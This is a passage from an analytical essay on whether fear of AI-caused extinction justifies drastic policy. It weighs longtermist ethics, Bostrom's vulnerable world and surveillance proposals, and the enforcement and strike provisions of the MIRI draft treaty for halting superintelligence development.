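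In one example, Torres imagines two longtermist philosophers choosing between two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other makes it very slightly more likely that 10^14 people will exist in the future. On the philosophers' figures the two are equally good, so they would have to toss a coin. This is a choice about whom to help, and Torres's inference from it to killing a million people also requires the assumption that killing is no worse than failing to save. Many longtermists deny this. William MacAskill, one of the best known, rejects the idea that the ends always justify the means and accepts moral limits on what people may do for a good result.

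Torres blames the combination of a utopia of near-infinite value with broadly utilitarian reasoning. That fits Häggström's president, whose reasoning depends on counting future people. It fits the TIME essay less well, because anyone as sure of extinction as Yudkowsky could support the same policy just to save people alive today. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, he hopes that with this policy "maybe Nina will live", and Nina is a child. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* criticizes Torres more generally for treating anyone who holds one of a cluster of futurist beliefs as holding them all, although many people worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

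Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose writing helped inspire effective altruism, makes a more careful version of the objection in *The Hinge of History* (Singer, 2021). He credits Torres with observing that a focus on extinction can make other problems seem almost insignificant and provide a rationale for doing almost anything to survive. He recalls that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, and that the Nazis used the goal of a thousand-year Reich to justify extermination. He says he is not suggesting that anyone who now holds the view would accept atrocities, but adds that Marx never contemplated that a regime ruling in his name would terrorize its people.

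Singer recommends reducing the risk of extinction by means that also benefit people alive now or soon, such as education and relief from poverty. He doesn't conclude that concern with extinction is mistaken, and as a utilitarian he could hardly say that surveillance or war is wrong regardless of its results. In his column he warns about what people might do with an idea, which is a weaker claim than the five-step argument needs.

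### Dropping the rule and keeping the concern

The easiest reply is to give up the lexical rule, which hardly anyone defends. Bostrom wrote that his Maxipok rule is "not a principle of absolute validity", because there are other moral ends. Torres can point to a less guarded passage, where Bostrom says existential catastrophe is the kind that "must be avoided at any cost". Readers who remember only that phrase will take away the lexical view, despite the qualifications around it.

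But giving up the lexical rule isn't enough, as the German example showed. A defender also needs a ceiling on value, a prohibition on killing, or some reason to ignore very small probabilities.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, tries to show that the subject matters without relying on reductions in risk as small as a billionth of a percentage point. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), he notes that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and suggests that good policies might lower the risk by 1 to 10 percent. This is a fair answer to people who think longtermism is a trick with tiny numbers, but it doesn't answer the charge that longtermism justifies too much, since a drastic measure is easier to defend when it removes a large risk than when it removes a tiny one.

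Belfield also replies that the accusation of justifying mass murder is a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results. That is true, and longtermists needn't be consequentialists. But applying to many theories doesn't weaken the objection, and those who accept the calculation still need to answer it.

A commenter on the paper by MacAskill and Assadi objected to calling Maxipok false. The commenter wrote that it is a heuristic, and that one should judge a heuristic by how often it gives good answers compared with others the same people might have adopted. This blocks step 5, but it also makes Singer's use of history relevant again. Marx's example can't show that a moral principle is untrue, but it is relevant to whether frightened governments can safely use a rule of thumb. If Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, much of what we need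 to know is how people would actually use it.

### Whether drastic acts would work

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky attacks the assumption that a terrible act must at least be effective. He asks how certain parents would have to be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies, and answers that their certainty is irrelevant because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He is writing about private violence, but the point holds for governments too. A state could bomb a data center and then find that the developers had copied their work elsewhere, or that other states had responded to the raid by building in secret.

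One of his readers thought the example too easy, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while the people whom a desperate person might attack really do contribute to AI. The reader suggested imagining someone who bombs nuclear power plants to end cancer. The attack would still probably fail, but seeing why requires some knowledge of what causes cancer. Likewise, nobody can dismiss a strike on a data center just by calling it desperate. Yudkowsky thinks that state force behind a worldwide ban would work, so he grants step 2 for the measure that made him notorious.

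Belfield rejects mass surveillance because he thinks the main dangers come from armed forces and large companies, so watching every private citizen would do enormous harm and add little safety. This is a sound reason against surveillance if he is right about where the danger comes from. Under the lexical rule, however, even a small gain in safety would justify surveillance, however great the harm.

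The Prindle Institute (2022) uses Singer's advice to give a more optimistic reply to the charge of fanaticism, arguing that for many people the best way to improve the distant future may be to improve the world today. If so, caring about the future would seldom give anyone a reason to do something extreme. But a reader of Singer's column thought it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty reduces the risk of extinction as much as targeted work such as AI safety research. The reader seems right, at least if the danger is as close as Yudkowsky believes, because improvements such as better schools won't stop a training run that starts next year.

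All these replies depend on the facts. They may show that the drastic measures people actually propose would fail, but Häggström can stipulate that his would succeed. Anyone who thinks the attack on Germany would be wrong even then has to object to the rule itself.

### Emergencies

According to step 4, the measures are plainly wrong, but some moral theories make exceptions for emergencies. The best-known account is in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) by the American political theorist Michael Walzer. Walzer holds that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in what he calls, after Churchill, a "supreme emergency". The danger must be both imminent and of an extraordinary kind, such as the destruction or enslavement of a whole people. His example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940, when a Nazi victory looked close and bombers were the only way of hitting back. He thought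 a decision to bomb German cities could be defended then. The emergency passed once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and he condemned the later raids, which killed far more people. He also thought that leaders who break the prohibition in an emergency remain guilty of breaking it.

Threshold deontology is a more general theory of the same kind. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists agree, but make an exception when enough is at stake. They would forbid killing an innocent person to save five others, but might permit it to save a million. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has objected that any threshold is arbitrary. If it is 1,000 lives, one must let 999 people die rather than kill an innocent person, but may kill if one more person is in danger.

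A further difficulty with ruin is whether a small chance of an enormous loss is enough. If the theory looks only at expected lives and includes future people, the ten billion in the German example would pass any threshold anyone is likely to set. Walzer's requirement of imminence gives a better answer, because a one-in-a-million chance is nothing like the prospect of defeat Britain faced in 1940. A usable emergency exception must therefore require the catastrophe to be likely as well as very large.

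Bostrom came close to such a position in *Existential Risks* (2002), long before the TIME essay. He imagines that a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble objects atom by atom. Designs for self-copying robots that could destroy the biosphere may already be on the internet, nobody has a defense, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Most countries agree to regulate the machines, but a few refuse. Bostrom would first try persuasion and pressure. If they failed, he would accept a strike on a sovereign state, because inaction would very probably lead to existential catastrophe. He adds that the attackers should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom would bear no blame.

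Torres summarizes this as keeping "preemptive aggression on the table to protect our posthuman future". The summary leaves out the demand for a high probability and the fact that the robots would kill everyone then alive. A commenter defending existential risk researchers replied to Singer's column that they had not seen a single prominent researcher publicly recommend violence of any kind. Bostrom's paper, which had been public for 19 years by then, does defend state violence, though only in an imagined case.

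Yudkowsky's proposal resembles Bostrom's, and in one way it is more limited than what Walzer allowed, since the target is a building, while the British were aiming at cities full of people. But in 1940 everyone could see that Germany had taken Paris and conquered most of its neighbors, although Britain's leaders still had to forecast the danger ahead. Bostrom says we can't wait for a visible demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration might be the end of humanity. That may be true, but it means that leaders would declare an emergency based on a forecast that other informed people reject.

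If emergency exceptions are legitimate, critics who raise this objection can't assume that a war to prevent ruin is always wrong. They can still cite Häggström's case, in which the lexical rule requires an attack to prevent a very unlikely danger, though neither Walzer nor Bostrom's 2002 paper would permit it. The rule fails because it treats a one-in-a-million danger the same as a near-certain one. Someone who proposes a strike only against near-certain extinction can accept that the rule fails and keep the proposal.

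### Dangerous beliefs and bad rules

Yudkowsky also answers that the objection is an appeal to consequences, the fallacy of rejecting a belief because it would be bad if people acted on it. He mocks the idea that superintelligence must be harmless because somebody who feared it might turn to violence. For that inference to work, he writes, the laws of physics would have to prevent any situation that could ever serve as an argument for violence.

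He is right about the factual belief. Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone depends on how such systems work and whether people can control them. The actions frightened people might take in response are not evidence for or against the belief.

But the five-step argument is about a decision rule, "Do whatever makes it least likely that AI kills everyone", and not about the factual claim that AI will probably kill everyone unless governments stop it. Philosophers routinely test such rules by asking what following them would involve, as Huemer did with his donor and the two artists. A person can accept every factual claim in the TIME essay and still reject the lexical rule because it would also require destroying Germany over a one-in-a-million threat. Refuting the rule gives no evidence about whether AI is safe.

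Singer worries instead about what will happen if many people come to see the world this way. One commenter replied that if a view is dangerous but true, people should be careful how they discuss it in public. The commenter added that critics should also consider the consequences of their own words, since comparing longtermism with Nazism might make people less willing to help future generations. These points are fair, but discretion is a poor policy for a rule about when states may use force, because citizens can't hold a government to limits they have never heard of. Bostrom wanted people to discuss the moral questions in advance, partly because democracies would otherwise find it hard to act.

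Another commenter thought that Singer's argument proves too much. When Singer began writing about the suffering of billions of farm animals, somebody could have told him that people might use suffering on that scale to justify genocide, and he would presumably have been unmoved. A third replied that moral views with firm prohibitions rule out atrocities on principle, whereas a pure utilitarian rules them out only as long as the expected results are bad. The second commenter countered that people who follow a prohibition on doing harm can still take part in an atrocity, citing Rwanda, where rich countries let a genocide happen by not intervening. The reply was that one can have a duty to prevent atrocities and a stronger duty never to commit one. That combination would forbid the attack on Germany, but it might also forbid a strike that risked killing millions to save everyone, which many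 people would find hard to accept.

### Ruin on both sides of the choice

So far we have assumed that the drastic measure lowers the risk of ruin. Real measures may also raise that risk, and then the rule may forbid the measure it seemed to require.

Suppose a large GPU cluster has a probability k of ending in ruin if nobody interferes, and an airstrike would certainly remove that danger. The strike has a probability w of starting a nuclear war, which in turn has a probability e of ending in ruin, through extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The strike lowers the total risk only if k is greater than w × e. If w is 20 percent and e is 5 percent, the strike carries a 1 percent risk of ruin. If e is 0.1 percent, that risk falls to 0.02 percent. For a cluster with a 0.5 percent risk of ruin, the lexical rule forbids the strike on the higher estimate of e and requires it on the lower one.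 Vice thought a strike by the US or China on the other's territory would certainly start a war. If that war were nuclear, both estimates of the strike's risk would be five times higher.

Nobody knows e, but Torres and Bostrom both seem to think it is low. Torres writes that an all-out nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilization, and thinks that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent recovery. If they are right, the danger of nuclear war gives somebody who follows the lexical rule little reason to hold back.

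Even when the rule forbids the strike, it does so only because of the small chance that a war would end in ruin. The much larger chance of a war that kills hundreds of millions of people and leaves survivors plays no part. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was very much greater than the difference between the first and second. The lexical rule goes further, because the deaths of 99 percent of humanity can only break a tie under it.

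If ruin matters so much because it is irreversible, permanent tyranny belongs in the same category. Bostrom's broader term, existential catastrophe, covers both tyranny of this kind and futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently, for instance because a stable global regime blocks new technology. By that standard, a ban on superintelligence that became a permanent halt might itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers. Maxipok could therefore forbid a ban that a rule aimed only at preventing extinction would require.

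Yudkowsky denies that a ban needs a worldwide tyranny. He writes that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons, but that governments greatly slowed their spread for some decades without one. That is a reason to think the risk of tyranny is small. Under the lexical rule, however, the risk must be smaller than the reduction in danger from AI, and nobody has measured either.

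Bostrom's 2012 paper explains why such comparisons are unreliable. If an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is probably far greater, so most of the real risk comes from the possibility that it is wrong. The same applies to an analysis which finds that a war would lower the risk of extinction by one chance in 100,000. Bostrom also thinks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its effect on total existential risk, "positive or negative", than for the lives themselves. Presumably the same is true of killing a billion people. The most important consideration would then be the effect on existential risk, and nobody knows whether the killing would raise or lower it.

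A different rule, maximin, needs no probabilities, because it compares options only by their worst possible outcomes. But ruin is possible whatever anyone does, so Bostrom points out that under maximin we should choose whatever is most enjoyable assuming the end is coming, which he says means we should all start partying.

A defender of the lexical rule could treat unknown differences in risk as ties and break them by comparing ordinary harms. This would usually rule out the war, because it would kill people and its effect on the chance of extinction is unknown. That is a sensible way to decide, but the priority given to ruin would then hardly affect policy.

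None of this does much to restrain someone who is almost certain of doom. If the cluster has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, the strike would lower the total risk even if it were sure to start a nuclear war with a 50 percent chance of ending in ruin. Someone who believes this will hold back only if they lower their estimate, doubt that the strike would work, or think there are things a state may not do even to prevent extinction.

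## Worldwide surveillance as a means of preventing ruin

Any ban on a dangerous technology depends on detecting violations. A secret data center, for example, has to be found before it can be bombed. Proposals for detecting violations range from counting computer chips to filming every person on Earth.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray balls are technologies that are moderately harmful or bring both benefit and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided drawing one through luck rather than caution. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

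Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the alternative history, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. A government might close every physics department, but eventually somebody would work out the secret or leak it. After explosions in a few cities, police would confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and perhaps execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until society is too broken to make more bombs.

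Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means the present world order, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

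Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as 15 percent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so most of his paper concerns disasters less severe than ruin. He chose this threshold because he thinks even disasters of that size could justify drastic measures.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. If a single attacker is enough, he guesses that persuading half of them to change their minds would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The remaining option is what he calls preventive policing, in which the state watches people closely enough to stop an attack while somebody is still preparing it.

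Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI programs interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to "freedom officers" in "patriot monitoring stations", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output, and Bostrom thinks savings on ordinary policing might more than cover it. He also discusses locking people up whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 percent chance that they will try to destroy a city. He thinks the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if a few cities had already been destroyed.

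### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom does not recommend building the panopticon, and the names in it read like satire. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis gives people a reason to favor stronger surveillance and global governance, but that other reasons might outweigh it. The paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments".

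He does endorse some smaller steps, mostly in biology. Governments could track dangerous materials and run background checks on people who work in certain laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a machine for it.

Bostrom also argues that governments would have to build a surveillance system in advance and keep it on standby. Such a system takes years to build, but they might have only hours or days to respond after a blogger explains how to turn a published result into a weapon. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests designing the system so that it runs only when several independent parties agree. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and that the extra risk of tyranny might be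 worth accepting in any case.

Bostrom declines to give a verdict on surveillance, but his paper is one-sided in effect. He works out the case for surveillance at length and, by his own account, says almost nothing about the drawbacks because they are already well known. A reader who took the paper as a complete assessment would miss most of those drawbacks.

Bostrom himself mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that people who suffer under a national government can sometimes "vote with their feet", but nobody can emigrate from a world government. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, asks scholars to be open about their moral and empirical assumptions and to make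 the field's judgments more democratic. That advice seems right here because the argument for surveillance depends on how many people would destroy a city if they could, and on how much privacy is worth giving up to stop them.

Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn makes it look more random than it is. Researchers often have some idea where their work is heading, and governments may be able to discourage a dangerous line of research without watching people in their homes. Bostrom accepts part of this. He suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give clues about which ones are harmful, and he recommends slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. But he thinks this would only delay a weapon that nobody can defend against.

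Belfield's objection to mass surveillance, that private citizens are not the main danger, applies to AI. Bostrom designed the panopticon to stop individuals, but he says a few powerful actors create the danger in a race to build superintelligence. The leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. Bostrom doubts that watching private citizens would help much with such dangers, and thinks it might worsen conflict between states. As long as training a leading AI system requires an enormous building full of specialized chips, inspectors can watch those buildings instead of private citizens.

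### Watching chips instead of people

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how such surveillance would work. Its draft treaty, which MIRI published in November 2025, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition's technical body would track AI chips from the factory to the data center. The draft counts them in H100-equivalents, each equal in computing power to one Nvidia H100 chip.

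| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a cluster of chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in a declared site under monitoring |
| Training a new system | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new system | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor |
| Training a new system | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of systems older than the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

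The upper limit is below the amount of compute used to train some models that already existed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the permitted amount. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with an undeclared cluster just under the hardware limit could therefore do a small training run, but a forbidden one would take more than two years.

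For runs between the two limits, American and Chinese inspectors would each have to give written approval at the site. They would check the code and could require changes, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. At the monitored sites, inspectors might install tamper-proof cameras, measure power consumption and rerun samples of the declared work. Slow cables between chips would also help, because with current methods training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Military and intelligence sites might get less intrusive inspections, whereas the TIME essay allowed "no exceptions".

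Making new chips in secret would be hard. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines TSMC needs. The draft treaty would require monitoring of factories from fabrication onwards and a halt to production wherever monitoring was impossible. It would also generally bar members from selling AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

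Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Scher and colleagues think that nobody can easily hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, expect difficulty below 100, and call the limit of 16 "challenging". The draft gives countries 120 days to declare and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the plan in its appendix allows two years to find the smallest ones. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Gathered in one place, 100,000 of these chips could complete a forbidden 10^24 FLOP training run in under three hours.

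The search for chips would also involve watching some people. The appendix suggests interviewing the technicians who install air conditioning in data centers, running sting operations against smugglers, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. Inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data center, since both use a lot of electricity. This is intrusive for those involved, but it is far less intrusive for ordinary people than wearing a camera around their necks, and someone who has never bought an AI chip would hardly notice it.

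The draft may be too weak where suspicion would be greatest. Inspecting a suspected site at short notice requires the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block such an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services to investigate the site.

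### How the net widens

A limit on computing power is a substitute for a limit on what AI can do, because nobody knows how to predict a system's abilities before training. Like the cap in the TIME essay, it would have to fall as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to train a system of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP now will take 10^24 / 3^t after t years. After about 4.2 years, 3^t passes 100 and the figure drops below 10^22, so a developer could build a system that is forbidden today in a run that needs no approval.

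By the same arithmetic, inspectors would have to lower the limit on cluster size from 16 chips to one after about two and a half years to prevent the same abilities. On the slower of the draft's two timetables, they would still be looking for the smallest clusters in the second year, when the necessary limit would already have fallen below two chips. After ten years, the original run would take about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in under five hours. A home computer a tenth as powerful would need about two days.

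These figures are an extrapolation, and there are reasons to expect slower change. The limit's proponents chose 10^24 because they think systems trained at that scale with current methods are safe, so the limit wouldn't have to fall immediately. Savings on very large runs may not carry over fully to small ones, and a ban on large runs would deprive researchers of their usual way of testing new ideas. But progress can also be faster than average. According to the same estimate, a single advance, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

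The draft therefore restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose systems, methods for spreading training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited category. If these rules reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 10 percent, the computation required for the 10^24 run would take about 48 years to fall below 10^22, and the limit of 16 chips would take about 29 years to shrink to one. A halt of several decades is hardly possible without such rules, so they are at least as important to the plan as monitoring chips.

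These measures also come much closer to surveillance of people. Each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies and 70,000 people who attend the main conferences. The number would approach a million if countries included hardware makers. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

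The research rules might not work. The authors admit that a small group testing a new approach to AI on ordinary computers would not be hard to hide, unlike a factory for advanced chips. They would rely partly on most researchers wanting to obey the law and keep their jobs.

If the rules failed, dangerous training would eventually be possible on consumer computers. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those computers, and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". A private person could then cause a catastrophe at home, which is the kind of danger for which Bostrom imagined the panopticon. The draft provides for monitoring a fairly small number of researchers so that governments never have to choose between monitoring everybody and giving up the ban.

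Surveillance could also expand because of AI systems that already exist. The draft mainly controls training, since its authors judged in August 2025 that running existing models would not obviously help anyone much in building superintelligence. They warned that if a model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to monitor how people used it, which they thought would require more invasive measures. In April 2026, Yudkowsky wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had proved able to find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. Cyberattacks are not AI research, but a model that dangerous makes it harder to leave the use of finished models unmonitored. Monitoring it would mean examining what people ask the models to do.

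### The charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that concentrates computing power in known places and tracks researchers. They mainly reply that the present course is worse. If a company manages to build a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight and few ways to stop them from holding power permanently. A halt would give societies time to set up safeguards first.

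This reply should appeal most to people who think superintelligence can be controlled. People who agree with MIRI that it can't be will expect no person or group to end up ruling. The reply also compares the treaty only with an unregulated race. Someone who fears both might prefer strict national licensing, although Scher and colleagues argue that no regulator yet knows how to make such systems safe.

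The cited precedents are less convincing. The United States already inspects nuclear plants, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. This is evidence that governments can do such things, but many people consider the surveillance an abuse. The proposed safeguards, such as narrow powers and openness about their use, are sensible. The division of power on the Executive Council gives China and the United States a veto over each other, but a researcher in Brazil or Kenya would have no comparable protection when the two agree.

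Yudkowsky answers that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship. People do not have to show obedience to the International Atomic Energy Agency in their daily lives. For nearly everyone, he writes, a rule against spending billions on smuggled chips and an illegal data center is "a very small addition to the list of things they must not do".

This is persuasive for today's largest data centers. The atomic agency monitors 700 declared nuclear facilities with some 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, and few people think of it as tyrannical. But the MIRI draft would cover clusters worth half a million dollars, which a university department might own. Nuclear inspectors have also been helped by the fact that enriching uranium has stayed difficult. Bostrom says scientists should not develop laser enrichment, a cheaper method. If the requirements for a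 bomb had fallen by a factor of three every year since 1945, the agency would have had to become far more intrusive or give up. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the controls, and Scher and colleagues note that with superintelligence a single such failure could be fatal.

### When tyranny is itself ruin

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the danger of lasting dictatorship in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He denies that the totalitarian governments of the 20th century fell because their systems didn't work. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved, and both ruled until they died. Their successors relaxed the system because they were no longer willing to accept the harm it caused. Caplan thinks this was mainly because freer countries existed, and senior officials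 could see that people there were richer and happier.

A dictatorship can try to solve this by cutting off contact with the outside world, but then it falls behind its rivals and may become weak enough for them to remove. Officials of a world government would have nothing to compare it with and no competitor to fear, so it could stagnate indefinitely. Caplan therefore thinks political unification is the development to avoid.

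Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5 percent. The figure falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25 percent if only one is left. He admits that these are guesses. A tyranny that ended after a thousand years would not be ruin, since people could recover from it, but he suggests that a permanent one might be worse than extinction.

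Caplan thinks better surveillance would make it easier to crush dissent but would do little to prolong a regime, because the real threat to it comes from secret skeptics within the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans that could expose those skeptics, or medicine that keeps a dictator alive. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives surveillance more weight, listing it with advanced AI and autonomous weapons among the technologies that might soon allow a regime to entrench itself. A halt to AI development would stop some of these tools from improving, but governments would still have their current ones, since the MIRI draft lets existing models keep running and AI can already sort through camera footage.

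On Caplan's reasoning, the draft is much less dangerous than a panopticon run by a world government, because it leaves every country in existence and is meant to end once the danger has passed. But he also describes how a treaty can grow into a government. Countries agree on a common policy about a global danger and put pressure on those that stay out, and the agency they create gradually takes over domestic decisions. His example is the environment, but the draft starts in a similar way, by giving members access to chips, banning exports to non-signatories and, as a last resort, allowing force. Its technical body would decide what people may compute and study for as long as the halt lasted.

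Caplan warns that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for a world government. He grants that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. He also disagrees with Scher and colleagues about what would happen without a treaty. In 2008 he thought it highly implausible that anyone who made an AI breakthrough could keep it to themselves long enough to dominate the world. If he was right, a halt would prevent less tyranny than its supporters claim. But the unregulated race may be the more likely route to a permanent dictatorship if a superintelligence could secure its owners' lead within months.

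## Treaties enforced by force, including against states that never signed

Inspectors can find a forbidden data center, but they can't close it if the host government refuses. For that case, the MIRI draft treaty sets out a series of penalties ending in military force. The penalties apply to countries that never joined as well as to members, so the draft puts the most disputed sentence of the TIME essay into legal language.

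### From export bans to airstrikes

The treaty would first put pressure on non-signatories through trade. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the public version of the text, denies them AI chips "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Members would also normally refuse to sell them the machines that make such chips. Members would need permission to sell them any other chip made with a 28-nanometer or finer process, including the processors in most phones and laptops. The harm to non-signatories would depend on how freely the treaty's technical body gave permission, which the draft does not specify.

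The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, says that under a partial ban, careful countries would slow down while reckless ones continued. Researchers would move to countries without rules, and companies there could undercut competitors that have to pay for monitoring. To encourage countries to join, the team would therefore give members access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted work, and rich members would help poorer ones with the costs. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and limits on raw materials. Researchers who moved abroad to do banned work would risk arrest.

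The team argues that the treaty could work without every country, because countries outside it could not easily replace their chips as these wore out or became obsolete. That is plausible for most countries, since a coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly the whole supply of chips. The argument is much less reassuring about a country that already owned a large stock of chips when the treaty began, and the team calls it vital that such countries join.

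When one member suspects another of a violation and files a complaint, the accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend force. A non-signatory has no comparable right to answer an accusation, although the Council may ask it for information.

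Article XII sets out what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks to sabotage a project, seizing chip clusters, and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". In their notes, Scher and colleagues give "narrowly targeted airstrikes" as an example, to be used only after all diplomacy has failed, though the article itself doesn't mention aircraft. Before taking protective actions, a member should normally have tried economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

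A member may skip the milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", a phrase that could apply to many cases. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP, so 10,000 of them would need a little over a day. The run would be over before the five days allowed for an explanation had passed. But the limit is deliberately low, and one run above it would probably not be a catastrophe. If a dangerous system needed a thousand times as much computation, 10,000 chips would take more than three years, which leaves time for sanctions. With 100,000 chips it would take about four months, and governments can take that long just to agree on what the sanctions should be.

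### Who decides on a strike

Under Article XII, any member may act alone, without the Executive Council's approval, if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to try. The government that wants to attack therefore decides for itself whether the evidence is credible, whether force is necessary and proportionate, and whether there is time to try anything else. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

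The definitions at the start of the draft make the evidence easier to obtain. Members are to assume that anyone who trains an AI system beyond the treaty's limits without authorization is aiming for superintelligence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of the TIME essay asked what would happen if Uganda tried to build an AI to cure a disease plaguing the country. Uganda could apply for a medical exemption only if it were a member, and the draft gives non-signatories no way to rebut the assumption about their aims. A strike would still have to be necessary, which it seldom would be if the coalition could refuse to sell Uganda the chips.

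Article XII also restricts the attackers. They must publish their purpose, their targets and the conditions under which they will stop, though they may delay this for security reasons. They may not annex territory, change the regime or take resources. They must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a weak requirement. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the owners surrender or destroy the chips, or when the attackers themselves decide the danger has passed.

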